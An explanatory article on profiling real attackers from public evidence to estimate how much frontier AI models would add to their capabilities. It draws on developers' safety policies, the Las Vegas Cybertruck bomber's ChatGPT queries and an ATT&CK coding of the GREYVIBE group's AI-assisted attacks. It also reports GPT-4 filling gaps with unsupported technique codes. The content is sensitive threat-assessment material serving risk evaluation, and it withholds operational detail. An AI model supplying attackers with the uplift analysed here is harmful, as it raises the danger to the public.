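# Profiling one attacker from public evidence to estimate what frontier AI would add

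## What an actor profile is and why AI developers need one

Before an AI company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day), its staff try to judge who could use the model to do serious harm that they could not have done without it. One source of evidence is an actor profile, a structured record of what one attacker or group has shown it can do. An analyst compiles the profile from manifestos, court files, press reports, official documents and interviews.

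How much a frontier model adds to an attack depends on the attacker as well as on the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires a harm to be "net new" before OpenAI puts the risk in its most closely watched category. A harm is net new if, without frontier AI, the attacker in question could not cause it today, or could not do so as cheaply or on as large a scale. A model might help a trained weapons chemist very little but make a large difference to a student, so the same harm could be net new for the student but not for the chemist.

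### Basic terms

A threat actor is a person or group that intends to cause harm, considered together with its skills and resources. One example is Conti, a criminal group that locked its victims' files and demanded payment. An actor profile of Conti would list the techniques its members used in known attacks, their skills, their money and their limits, with a source for each entry. A technique is one way of achieving one step of an attack, described generally enough to compare across actors. For example, many groups use the technique of emailing an employee a malicious attachment.

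The baseline is what the actor could do without the AI model in question, using search engines, books, other people and older tools. For a gang whose members write clumsy English, the baseline includes hiring a translator. Uplift is how much AI changes the actor's chance of success, speed, scale or cost from that baseline. If AI lets the gang produce in an afternoon the fluent emails that would have taken a translator a week, the uplift is mostly the time and the translator's fee saved, since the gang could already have bought the fluency.

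An actor's floor is the least it must be able to do, given what it has already done. A gang that has broken into one hospital's network can break into others with equally weak defenses. An actor's ceiling is the most it could do with its resources and the best use of the tools it can get. Five people with $50,000 can rent servers and buy stolen passwords, but they cannot pay twenty specialists for a year. Their ceiling rises if a model can do some of the specialists' work cheaply.

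### One attacker or a class of attackers

AI developers mostly plan for a class of people, such as "a novice with a science degree", rather than for a named group such as Conti. A class description doesn't include any particular attacker's history, but it lets developers decide how much capability is too much, choose suitable participants for a test, and think about people who have not attacked anyone yet.

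That last use is the main argument for profiling classes of attackers rather than named cases. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) observes that cybersecurity analysts have organized their work around attackers' observed behavior for more than a decade, with tools such as ATT&CK, a public list of techniques maintained by the research organization MITRE. Zhang considers such tools well suited to investigating an incident but less suited to a release decision, where the developer has to reason about attackers who do not exist yet, and proposes describing classes by six attributes instead. The objection has force because a named attacker's record ends with the last known attack, and the next attacker may not resemble anyone already on record.

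But class descriptions come from named cases. Zhang based the scheme's funding levels on sums that real attackers had spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released the nerve agent in 1995, about $69 million. The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 cost no more than $75. The word "terrorist" covers all of these, though the largest sum is nearly a million times the smallest. A profile of a named actor lets an analyst check whether any real person fits a class, which combinations of skill, money and patience occur, and where such people got stuck.

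An actor profile also bears on a dispute over how dangerous terrorists' use of AI is. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) reports that some terrorism scholars regard this use as ad hoc and experimental and the danger as overstated, while others see AI as a force multiplier that groups already use for recruitment and planning. Hypothetical attackers can't settle the dispute, because only real groups leave evidence of what they did, even if there is little of it. Heath sides with those who see a current threat and calls for a permanent channel through which platforms, AI companies and governments would share and check intelligence on terrorists' use of AI. Heath finds that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently treats terrorism as a separate risk area in its main safety framework, although OpenAI does mention terrorists as possible users of weapons of mass destruction.

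### Whom developers plan for

Many developers publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, counts twelve such developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhang read the policies of twelve developers as they stood on April 21, 2026, and copied out every phrase that described the attackers themselves in two areas: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

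The phrases are short and describe different things. For weapons, Amazon plans for "a non-subject matter expert", which could be anyone from a schoolchild to a history professor. OpenAI's "novice" is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes the schoolchild. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes their resources but not their knowledge, so a virologist with no money would qualify. For cyberattacks, the startup Magic is far more specific, imagining an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking critical infrastructure.

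Zhang found no description of an attacker for either area in the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, and none for cyberattacks in Anthropic's. The largest gap is among makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not made such disclosures, although they cannot recall a model once its parameters are public.

AI developers use similar terms for low-skill attackers but have different people in mind. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports a convergence on "non-expert uplift" as the critical threshold in biology. A model crosses it by meaningfully reducing the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors need. Amazon's non-expert and OpenAI's novice both fit that term, though they are different people. For cyber risks, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks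 in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) goes further and recommends openly stating the assumptions behind a threat model. These include how capable the attackers are, from novices up to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled, patient intruders often backed by states.

Zhang's survey covers only published text, so it is good evidence of what an outsider can check. It is weak evidence of what the companies know, because OpenAI keeps threat models that an internal committee reviews, and other companies may well have detailed descriptions that they prefer not to publish, since a detailed account of a plausible attack is itself a hazard.

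The wording also changes between versions. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Zhang read, the example of the stronger attacker, who might develop a new kind of weapon, was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic (2026) revised that threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the example is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities, which is much easier to picture and to test for. Google's wording has changed less. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a new glossary with no entry for "threat actor" or "uplift", and the framework still doesn't define low to medium resourced actors.

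### Why a test result needs an actor

Vague wording matters because, as Zhang argues, a dangerous-capability test does not measure a fixed property of the model, like its size. Zhang illustrates this with two invented attackers, both of whom could be described as "moderately capable actors". One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has access to a university laboratory and several months to spend, but little money. The other is a criminal gang of five with rented infrastructure, a fair budget and some skill with AI tools, but little knowledge of its targets and no willingness to spend more than a week.

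But the researcher and the gang need different things from a model. The researcher already knows the biology and might benefit from help with planning and logistics, while the gang lacks facts about its targets that a model could supply. If a model scores high on questions of specialist knowledge but poorly on long planning tasks, developers have reason to worry about attackers like the gang and can be fairly reassured about attackers like the researcher. The type of attacker also affects who should take part in a human uplift study, which compares people who have a model with similar people who do not. Second-year undergraduates can stand in for a novice, but developers would learn little from their results about a trained microbiologist.

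Even the scoring rule contains an assumption about the attacker. Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, five attempts give a chance of about 10 percent and a hundred attempts about 87 percent. Zhang asks which count is realistic, and the answer depends on the attacker's time and money, and on whether the attacker can recognize an attempt that worked, which may take expertise.

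Three leading developers measure uplift from different baselines, so each result is what Zhang calls "a delta against a different zero". OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new kinds of weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For example, if an attacker completes a step 10 percent of the time with a search engine, 25 percent with a chatbot from 2023 and 40 percent with a new model, the new model's uplift is 30 percentage points against Google's baseline and 15 against Anthropic's.

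Vague descriptions of actors make reassurances as hard to interpret as warnings. Zhang notes that in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Readers can't tell how serious that finding was unless they know whether the phrase covers five countries or fifty.

Zhang argues that companies can use a common scheme to describe attackers without agreeing on which ones to fear, and that the scheme would only make their disagreements visible. That seems right as a response to the objection that companies have good reasons to worry about different attackers and that a common scheme would force them to agree. A harder problem is that a precise description may not fit any real attacker. Magic's policy, for example, describes a student-level hacker with a million dollars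 to spend on computing. Such a person would be unusual, and finding out whether attackers combine modest training with that much money requires looking at real ones.

### The method in four steps

Profiling starts from a real attacker and works toward an estimate of what AI would add. It has four steps.

1. Collect the evidence. An analyst gathers what is public about one attacker and notes where each claim comes from and how far to trust it. There may not be much. Of 1,360 cases in an American study of terrorism that Zhang draws on, only 272 had usable information about how long the planning took.
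2. Code the evidence against a taxonomy. The analyst matches each reported act to an entry in a technique taxonomy, a shared and numbered list, so that different people describe the same behavior in the same way. An act that nobody reported gets no entry, whether or not it happened.
3. Estimate uplift step by step. For each part of the attack the analyst compares what the actor managed at the baseline with what the same actor could have managed with a given model. The most important part is the bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of success, because help with the easy steps changes little if the hard one stays hard.
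4. State a floor and a ceiling. The floor follows from what the actor has done. The ceiling is a judgment about things that have not happened, and it moves whenever better tools come within the actor's reach.

An error in an early step carries through to the final range. If the public record omits an attacker's failed experiments, the coding will omit them too, the analyst may misidentify the bottleneck, and the range will look better supported than it is. The question is whether each of the four steps is reliable when the analyst has only the evidence an outsider can find.

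## Collecting and grading public evidence about one attacker

An analyst outside government can rarely question an attacker or read police files, so they have to rely on what other people have published for their own reasons. A profile has to include the attacker's skill, money, time and helpers, and no single kind of source covers all four well.

### What each kind of source can show

Attackers' own writings can contain details that nobody else witnessed. The manifesto of the 2011 Norwegian attacker, for example, includes a diary of the preparations, and a diary can show how long each step took and which attempts failed. But people write manifestos to impress, recruit or frighten readers, so they have reason to exaggerate their skill and support. Gill (2020), in *The Data Collection Challenge*, an account of building a database of lone terrorists, rates attackers' statements as only somewhat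 reliable because they are especially likely to be dishonest. Private notes and messages are usually better evidence, and there may be many of them. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, a study of 55 lone attackers, found that most were bad at secrecy and revealed their motives and abilities months or even years ahead.

A charging document sets out what prosecutors say the accused did, often with dates, purchases, sums of money and accomplices. Prosecutors pick the details that prove a crime, so if a purchase and a threatening message are enough to prove intent, they have little reason to add that the accused could never have made the device work. The document may also attribute other people's planning to the accused. Gill describes cases in which a court convicted one person of a plot and it later became clear that confidential informants had played a key part in steering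 it.

Trial records are better, because the defense can challenge the evidence. Gill ranks court transcripts and final rulings as the most reliable sources, with indictments and sworn affidavits just below. But a court may be able to decide whether the accused is guilty without finding out how skilled they were, and a guilty plea can end the case before much evidence comes out. Until there is a verdict, the claims are allegations, as Zoschak and Keneally (2026) warn in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*.

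Civil complaints need still more caution, because plaintiffs' lawyers write them to win a case. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) draws on lawsuits against OpenAI to describe how ChatGPT behaved toward the person who killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. No court had tested the claims in those lawsuits.

Police can search phones, homes and bank accounts, so their statements are often the first good evidence about money and helpers. These statements matter even more for AI use, because outsiders learn of chatbot conversations mainly when police, a company or a court discloses them. But officials often speak before an investigation is over, choose what to release and have their own purposes. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general said that chat logs showed ChatGPT advising the suspect in a university shooting, according to Ars Technica's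 *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). The attorney general's office had read the logs, which few other people had, but it was also using them as grounds to open a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

Reporters find people whom the police never quote, such as neighbors, colleagues and former teachers. Gill rates local newspapers' trial coverage as reliable because it is often much more detailed than national coverage. National stories tend to repeat one another, and they fill gaps with guesses. Gill gives the example of a man who stabbed two counterterrorism officers in Melbourne in 2014. His family had urged him to see a counselor, apparently because they were worried that he was becoming an extremist, though their advice could be read as a sign of mental illness.

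Leaked internal messages are rarer. In early 2022, after the ransomware gang Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone published tens of thousands of the gang's chat messages. Members of a criminal group discuss wages, working hours, broken tools and who can fix them, so a leak can contain evidence of their skill, money, time and helpers. The members were not writing for the public, so they had less reason to exaggerate, although people also exaggerate to their bosses. The leaker chooses what to publish and could alter it, and the chats leave out whatever members settled in person.

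In interviews, former members can explain things nobody wrote down, such as who taught a skill and how many weeks a recruit needed to learn it. Interviews are the main public evidence on how Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria, uses AI. An interviewee may play down their own role, exaggerate the group's power, or hope that cooperating will help them get amnesty. Many members saw only their own unit, so a sincere account can still be wrong about the whole group.

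### What open sources miss

Gill's team built its first database of lone attackers from open sources, mostly news archives. A later project with Greater Manchester Police used confidential evidence. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 people who carried out or planned lone attacks in the United Kingdom between 1995 and 2015. Police analysts coded the cases from police files, intelligence reports, interviews with case officers and, where they existed, psychological reports. They removed the names before researchers at University College London saw the data.

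The results broadly matched those of open-source studies, which is encouraging for anyone with only public evidence. But Gill found that the confidential files had finer detail on what attackers told other people, what bystanders noticed and what extremist material the attackers had used.

That last category bears directly on skill. Gill and colleagues report that investigators found bomb-making manuals at the homes or on the property of 71.4 percent of the 49 people. The figure was 50.4 percent in Gill's open-source database and 17.5 percent in a separate project, Countering Lone Actor Terrorism. The three samples use different definitions, and one covers only Britain, so missing evidence can't explain the whole gap. Still, if an analyst reads forty news stories about an attacker and none mentions a manual, that is very weak evidence that the attacker didn't have one.

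A more general problem is that news stories seldom report what an attacker did not do. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers in Gill's database were a definite "no", so the team counted anything short of a clear "yes" as a "no". That is workable for comparing many cases but risky in a profile of one person. If the attacker took a chemistry course that no source mentions, the profile will show no training in chemistry, and the estimate of what AI would add will be too high. Zoschak and Keneally, who coded 74 attacks and plots in the United States in 2025, kept "unknown" and "unclear" as separate answers, which is the safer rule here.

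The encouraging result may not extend to groups. Gill found information about education in open sources for 65 percent of the lone attackers but for fewer than 10 percent of members of the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican armed group. Lone attacks are unusual, so reporters investigate them closely, whereas trials of IRA members were routine news. Confidential files were also incomplete, and each British police force kept its records in its own way.

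The closed files also provide a baseline. According to Gill and colleagues, 81.6 percent of the 49 people had learned about attack methods from virtual sources, and only about 16 percent had hands-on training. All of these cases date from 2015 or earlier, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Learning from a screen was already normal for such people, so an attacker who reportedly learned from a chatbot was using a new tool for a common practice.

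### Grading the source and the claim

The analyst has to record how far to trust each piece of evidence. *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation*, by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues, describes NATO's intelligence standard, which gives every item two grades. The first is a letter for the source, based on its record: A for completely reliable, B for usually reliable, C for fairly reliable, D for not usually reliable, E for unreliable, and F for a source with no record. The second is a number for the claim, based on how it fits with everything else the analyst knows: 1 for confirmed by other sources, 2 for probably true, 3 for possibly true, 4 for doubtful, 5 for improbable, and 6 for a claim nobody can judge.

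The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular item is true. For example, if an officer with an excellent record passes on a rumor that contradicts the suspect's phone records, the item might be graded A5.

A 1 differs from a 2 mainly in that the analyst must be certain the confirming report has a different origin. British police use a shorter scale with a similar rule. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* allows officers to upgrade second-hand information only if it is supported by other evidence that is independent and "not from the same original source".

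If ten newspapers report that a suspect trained as a chemist, but all ten got this from one police spokesperson, the analyst has only one source. If the spokesperson misread a file, all ten stories are wrong. A story that relied on the university's records would be a second source and could raise the claim's grade from a 2 to a 1.

Without help, people are bad at telling independent confirmation from repetition of a single source. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when its apparent support came from repeating one source as when it came from independent primary sources. Later research described in UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) suggests that people do better when someone explains where the information came from and how the original sources reached their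 conclusions. For a profile, this means tracing each claim to the first person who made it and listing that person, rather than the newspaper, as the source.

As Ulicny and colleagues point out, the NATO scale assumes a fairly small set of sources with known records. It gives every new source an F, which is a serious weakness for public evidence because neighbors, leakers and anonymous officials are nearly always new. If every item is an F6, the analyst can conclude nothing. Gill's ranking by type of document helps, because an analyst who has never heard of a particular court can still trust its transcripts more than an opinion blog. The letter grade should also depend on the subject. A police department may be very reliable about what was on a phone and much less so about whether a chatbot's answer made any difference.

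### The Las Vegas explosion of January 2025

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the truck exploded. The blast slightly injured seven people and barely damaged the hotel, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025).

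Sheriff Kevin McMahill said at a news conference on January 7 that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without giving his identity, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. McMahill called it the first U.S. case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help "build a particular device". OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Police did not disclose ChatGPT's answers, according to a report carried by television station KEYT.

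Technology sites then made ChatGPT's role sound larger. TechSpot called it "instrumental in ensuring the explosion succeeded", and Tom's Hardware described some of its answers as crucial, though both were reporting on the same news conference. Other outlets ran similar text. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), which appeared in Fortune, has the same opening sentence as the MPR News story. One sheriff is the source for most of the many headlines about ChatGPT's role that a search for the case brings up.

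Better evidence came out later. In November 2025 the Las Vegas police published a 78-page review. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025), investigators had obtained 62 search warrants and used phone, bank and vehicle data to retrace Livelsberger's route. They concluded that he had acted alone and had used generative AI in planning. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, reports that police technicians recovered his chat history from one of his phones. Once police named the driver, an OpenAI investigator also checked whether he had used ChatGPT, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026).

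The police and OpenAI may each have had a copy of the conversation, and OpenAI's reply confirms that it took place, so the claim nearly earns a 1. A 2 is safer because OpenAI said it was helping the police, and outsiders can't tell whether the sheriff was describing the phone's contents or OpenAI's records.

News reports can differ even on simple facts. The Review-Journal's article on the police review gives seven people injured, while Fox News and The Black Vault, writing about the same document, give six. Scripps News reported in January that the FBI had confirmed that Livelsberger wrote a letter sent to a podcast, but ten months later The Black Vault still described the text as unverified. An analyst should check the injury count against the review, and the letter's authorship against the FBI's own statement, before using either.

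The table gives grades for the claims that matter most for a profile. The grades are judgments, and another careful analyst might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Claim | Source | Grade | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livelsberger asked ChatGPT about explosives and related purchases | Las Vegas police and OpenAI, in CBS News | B2 | He used a chatbot while planning | That the answers changed the attack |
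| ChatGPT helped him build the device | The sheriff, in MPR News | B6 | Police thought the exchange important | Uplift, since police released no answers |
| ChatGPT was "instrumental" | TechSpot, from the same news conference | C6 | Nothing beyond the sheriff's statement | A second source for uplift |
| ChatGPT gave public information and warnings | OpenAI, in CBS News | C3 | He could have found the same facts elsewhere | That he would have found them as quickly |
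| He acted alone | Police review, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal | B2 | No accomplice in the attack | That nobody had taught him useful skills |
| He was a Special Forces soldier who had deployed twice to Afghanistan | Officials, in MPR News | A2 | A baseline well above a novice's | Any particular skill with explosives |

OpenAI's statements about its own product get a C because the company has the logs but also an obvious interest in how the public interprets them.

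The first row proves that Livelsberger used ChatGPT. To show uplift, an analyst would also need to know what ChatGPT answered, whether he already knew it, whether he acted on it, and how he would have managed without it. The public evidence settles none of these questions. On the day the sheriff said that ChatGPT had helped with the device, officials were still unsure what had set off the explosion, so they could hardly have known which answers contributed to it.

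Livelsberger reportedly asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. CBS News reports that he had considered attacking a site in Arizona before he changed his plans, and he also drove through the state on his way to Las Vegas. The question may have concerned the abandoned attack or just a stop on the road. Either way, a search engine could probably have answered it in a few minutes, so the uplift would be the few minutes saved.

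His background makes large uplift less likely, though it doesn't rule it out. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the Army, he held two Bronze Stars and a combat infantry badge. Such a record is good evidence of experience with weapons and calm under pressure, but poor evidence of what he knew about improvised devices, because medals don't show what training he had.

OpenAI's reply doesn't prove that there was no uplift, either, because public facts may still take hours to find and put together. TechSpot reported that the questioning took about an hour, and Atkinson (2025) reported in *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* that it happened the day before the attacker rented the truck. That hour may have saved him a weekend of searching, or it may only have confirmed what he knew. The experts Atkinson consulted disagreed about how worrying the episode was, which is not surprising,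 since nobody outside the investigation had seen the answers. The right entry in a profile is "used a chatbot for about an hour while planning; effect unknown".

The answers may never become public. Livelsberger is dead and cannot be tried, so there will be no criminal trial transcripts, the source Gill ranks highest. The Department of Defense classified his manifesto on January 9, 2025, and The Black Vault reports that the classification ended the local investigation.

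### What to leave out

A responsible profile omits technical instructions. "Asked a chatbot about explosives" is specific enough for an analyst to compare the case with others, while the exact questions, materials and quantities would mainly help imitators. The risk is greatest where an attack went wrong, because identifying the step that failed can easily turn into explaining how to fix it. The profile should name that step without further technical detail.

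A profile should leave out private people unless they affected what the attacker could do. Michigan Public's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion* (2025) quotes an anonymous official on Livelsberger's marriage. The official was relaying what investigators had heard in interviews, so the item would get a low grade, and it has no bearing on Livelsberger's skill or money. Where a relative did matter, a description without a name, such as "a family member lent money", is enough. Former members of an attacker's group who give interviews need more protection, since the group may take revenge.

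A profile should also leave out the attacker's propaganda. Fox News reports that investigators concluded Livelsberger wanted to make "a very big, very public statement", and reprinting his letters would help him make it. A profile can briefly note that he had political and personal grievances. His private log is more useful than the letters because it records when he bought guns and collected the truck, and police could check those entries against other records.

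These omissions make a profile harder for outsiders to check. British police face the same difficulty with informants. Under the College of Policing's guidance, they should write a second report without the identifying details, cross-reference it to the original, and store the original securely. Analysts can similarly publish the grades and general claims, state what kind of detail they removed, and keep the full file for trusted reviewers.

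## Coding the evidence against a shared list of techniques

Two accurate reports about the same gang can be hard to compare. One might describe a fake invoice sent to the accounts department and the other "social engineering of finance staff", and a reader can't tell whether these are the same behavior. Coding both reports against a shared list of techniques is meant to remove that doubt. MITRE's list of cyberattack techniques, ATT&CK, is a good place to see how well this works because researchers have examined its contents closely.

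### The structure of ATT&CK

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's design document, separates an attacker's goals from the means of reaching them. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as Persistence, which means keeping access to a computer after it restarts. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as setting up a scheduled task that relaunches the malicious program. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are more specific and often apply to one operating system. Procedures are the exact ways particular groups have carried out a technique, and ATT&CK includes them only as examples. Techniques and sub-techniques have numbers, such as T1566 for Phishing and T1566.002 for phishing with a link.

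The same act can have different codes depending on its purpose. If attackers delete files to hide their tracks, Strom and colleagues would code it as File Deletion, under a tactic for avoiding detection. If they delete files to cripple the victim, the code is Data Destruction, under a tactic called Impact. A coder therefore has to know, or guess, why the attackers did something.

MITRE released the first public version of ATT&CK in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. The main part of the current version covers office networks and cloud services, and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Mobile phones and industrial control systems have separate lists.

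ATT&CK also has pages for 182 groups. Each gives the group's names, a short description, the software it has used and a list of its techniques, with a reference for each. A group page looks a lot like an actor profile, but it has no fields for the group's size, money or skill, or for how confident the coder was.

MITRE revises the list about twice a year, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and some revisions are large. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that MITRE had split Defense Evasion, the tactic that used to contain File Deletion, into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. A profile from 2025 and one from today may therefore put the same act under different tactics, so analysts should record which version of the list they used.

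### Coding a report on GREYVIBE

The security company WithSecure gave the name GREYVIBE to a Russian-speaking group that has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025. Hassan Nejad's *GREYVIBE* summarizes the company's investigation. The case makes a good exercise because the group used AI heavily and made revealing mistakes.

*Mapping to ATT&CK from Narrative Reports* (Pennington, 2020), a MITRE training course, teaches coding in five steps: find a behavior, research it, identify the tactic, choose the technique, and compare the result with another analyst's. Pennington suggests looking for verbs to find behaviors. Hassan Nejad reports that the group's emails to selected victims "typically contained links to malicious ZIP or RAR archives", so the behavior is sending a link. A statement that the victims included military and business organizations would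 get no code, because it doesn't describe anything the attackers did.

The research step matters here because the archives were stored on Google Drive and similar file-sharing services, and the emails only linked to them. The goal was to get into the victim's computer, so the tactic is Initial Access, and the right code is Spearphishing Link (T1566.002). A coder who skimmed the sentence and noticed only the word "ZIP" might easily have chosen Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001).

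Another sentence describes LegionRelay, a program the group made to control infected computers, which "communicates with its command-and-control server through REST API methods". This means the infected computer and the group's server exchange ordinary web requests. The tactic is Command and Control and the technique is Web Protocols (T1071.001). LegionRelay also runs the operators' commands in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, so the same passage supports a second code, PowerShell (T1059.001), under the tactic Execution.

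The group also used AI to generate images for fake websites that posed as Ukrainian adult clubs and infected visitors' devices. The images were material for later attacks, so the tactic is Resource Development. Until this year, a coder would have struggled to find a technique that fit. The security company SCYTHE reports that the list's April version added "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", and "Generate Content" fits the images better.

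The last step is to record the source of each claim and a grade on the two-part NATO scale. All the evidence comes from WithSecure, so no claim can be graded 1, which requires independent confirmation.

| Reported behavior | Tactic | Technique | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed links to malicious archives | Initial Access | Spearphishing Link (T1566.002) | B2 |
| Controlled infected computers through web requests | Command and Control | Web Protocols (T1071.001) | B2 |
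| Ran commands in PowerShell | Execution | PowerShell (T1059.001) | B2 |
| Generated images for fake websites with AI | Resource Development | Generate Content | B2 |

Other claims about AI deserve a lower grade. WithSecure found traces of AI tools in the images themselves, but Hassan Nejad has only moderate confidence that the group used language models to write several of the programs that disguise its malicious code. An analyst might grade that claim B3.

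An analyst can be confident that a behavior occurred and still be unsure who was behind it. In March and April 2026, WithSecure saw attackers using websites that posed as charities buying drones for the Ukrainian army. The attackers shared servers and tools with GREYVIBE, but WithSecure tracks their activity separately while it investigates the connection. Adding the charity sites to GREYVIBE's profile without qualification would overstate the evidence, so it is safer to list them with a note that the attribution is uncertain.

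### How reliable the codes are

CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, found that ATT&CK codes are "easy to get wrong". It helped create Decider, a tool that guides the coder to a technique through a series of questions about what the attacker did.

In an example from Pennington's course, two analysts coded the same material, listed eight techniques between them, and agreed on three. The example is meant to teach the value of comparing notes, not to measure how often trained coders disagree. But most of the differences are techniques that only one analyst listed, and a profile by a single coder would contain the same gaps with nobody to notice them.

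Analysts disagree on some codes because the taxonomy's categories overlap. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) point out in *From IOCs to Group Profiles* that ATT&CK has three overlapping codes for a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) in a device's built-in software. Different analysts could reasonably choose any combination of them.

Saha and colleagues also found evidence that MITRE's contributors miss some techniques. They downloaded 920 reports that ATT&CK cites and searched the text for technique numbers, which some security companies list at the end of their reports. Only 122 contained any, but those 122 mentioned 470 different techniques, while ATT&CK's pages for all 152 groups then on the list had just 451 between them. Contributors may have rejected some of the companies' technique numbers as mistaken, but they are unlikely to have done so systematically. Many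 reports also describe behavior without giving any technique numbers.

Language models could read far more reports than people can. Saha and colleagues tested GPT-4 on one report about a group called Lyceum. They removed the report's table of eight techniques and had the model code the remaining text. It returned eleven codes. Two were in the table, and a manual check found that two more were valid, so seven were wrong. An older program that used hand-written rules did much better on a different test, which used a proprietary dataset. Saha and colleagues report that over 82 percent of its codes were right and that it found over 82 percent of the codes it should have.

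The result is a poor guide to how a current model would score, because GPT-4 is far weaker than today's models and one report is a tiny sample. But one of the errors is worth watching for with any model. GPT-4 listed a technique for finding other computers on a network. When asked to justify this, it answered that the report did not specifically mention the behavior but that many malicious programs do such things. In an actor profile, this error is worse than missing a code, because a coder who fills gaps with typical behavior raises the floor without evidence.

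### How little the codes distinguish one group from another

Saha and colleagues tested whether groups could be recognized by their techniques, using the April 2024 version of ATT&CK. They found that only 52 of the 152 groups, or 34 percent, had a technique that ATT&CK linked to no other group. Software was more distinctive in ATT&CK, where 73 percent of groups had used a program not linked to any other group, but the figure was only 24 percent in Malpedia, a German-run database with 800 groups. When the researchers combined both databases and added the software flaws that each group had exploited, 64 percent of the 807 groups still had nothing unique to them.

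Even the unique entries may reflect missing data. ATT&CK linked only one group, the Russian hackers called APT28, to Network Denial of Service, which means flooding a network until it stops working. This attack is common, and other groups have surely used it. WithSecure likewise first thought that only GREYVIBE used a tool called PhantomRelay, then found versions of it in apparently unrelated criminal attacks.

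These findings most undermine attempts to identify an unknown attacker from its behavior. Strom and colleagues had already advised against doing that from techniques alone. An actor profile starts from a known attacker, so it does not need a distinctive signature. But common techniques also reveal little about ability, since a list of them could describe a careless gang or a disciplined intelligence service. Spearphishing Link, Web Protocols and PowerShell, three of the four codes in the GREYVIBE table, each appear in the profiles of at least a quarter of the groups that Saha and colleagues studied.

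A short list of techniques is also poor evidence that an attacker is limited, because a missing entry usually means only that nobody reported the behavior. Half of the groups had 14 or fewer techniques listed, and four had none. Nearly half of ATT&CK's techniques (388 of 839) were not linked to any group, although MITRE mostly adds techniques that someone has seen attackers use.

### Which techniques analysts over-record

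The errors are systematic. Pennington warns coders about novelty bias, the tendency to record an exotic technique and skip a dull one. An attacker who alters data in transit is more exciting than another who uses PowerShell. Coders also tend to choose techniques they already know, especially if they pick a code before identifying the tactic.

The sources have biases of their own. Security companies wrote 92 percent of the reports behind ATT&CK's group pages, according to Pennington, while the press supplied 5 percent and governments 3 percent. These companies see what their sensors detect on customers' computers, so their reports probably miss thefts that set off no alarm and thefts from businesses that can't afford such protection. Strom and colleagues note that victims and investigators never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover.

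Novelty bias also distorts how attackers' techniques appear to change over time. In an abstract for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* conference, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years. He blames the impression of constant change on new technology, uneven visibility and the industry's fascination with sophistication. The most common techniques in Saha and colleagues' data fit this view. For example, more than half of the 152 groups had tricked someone into opening a malicious file.

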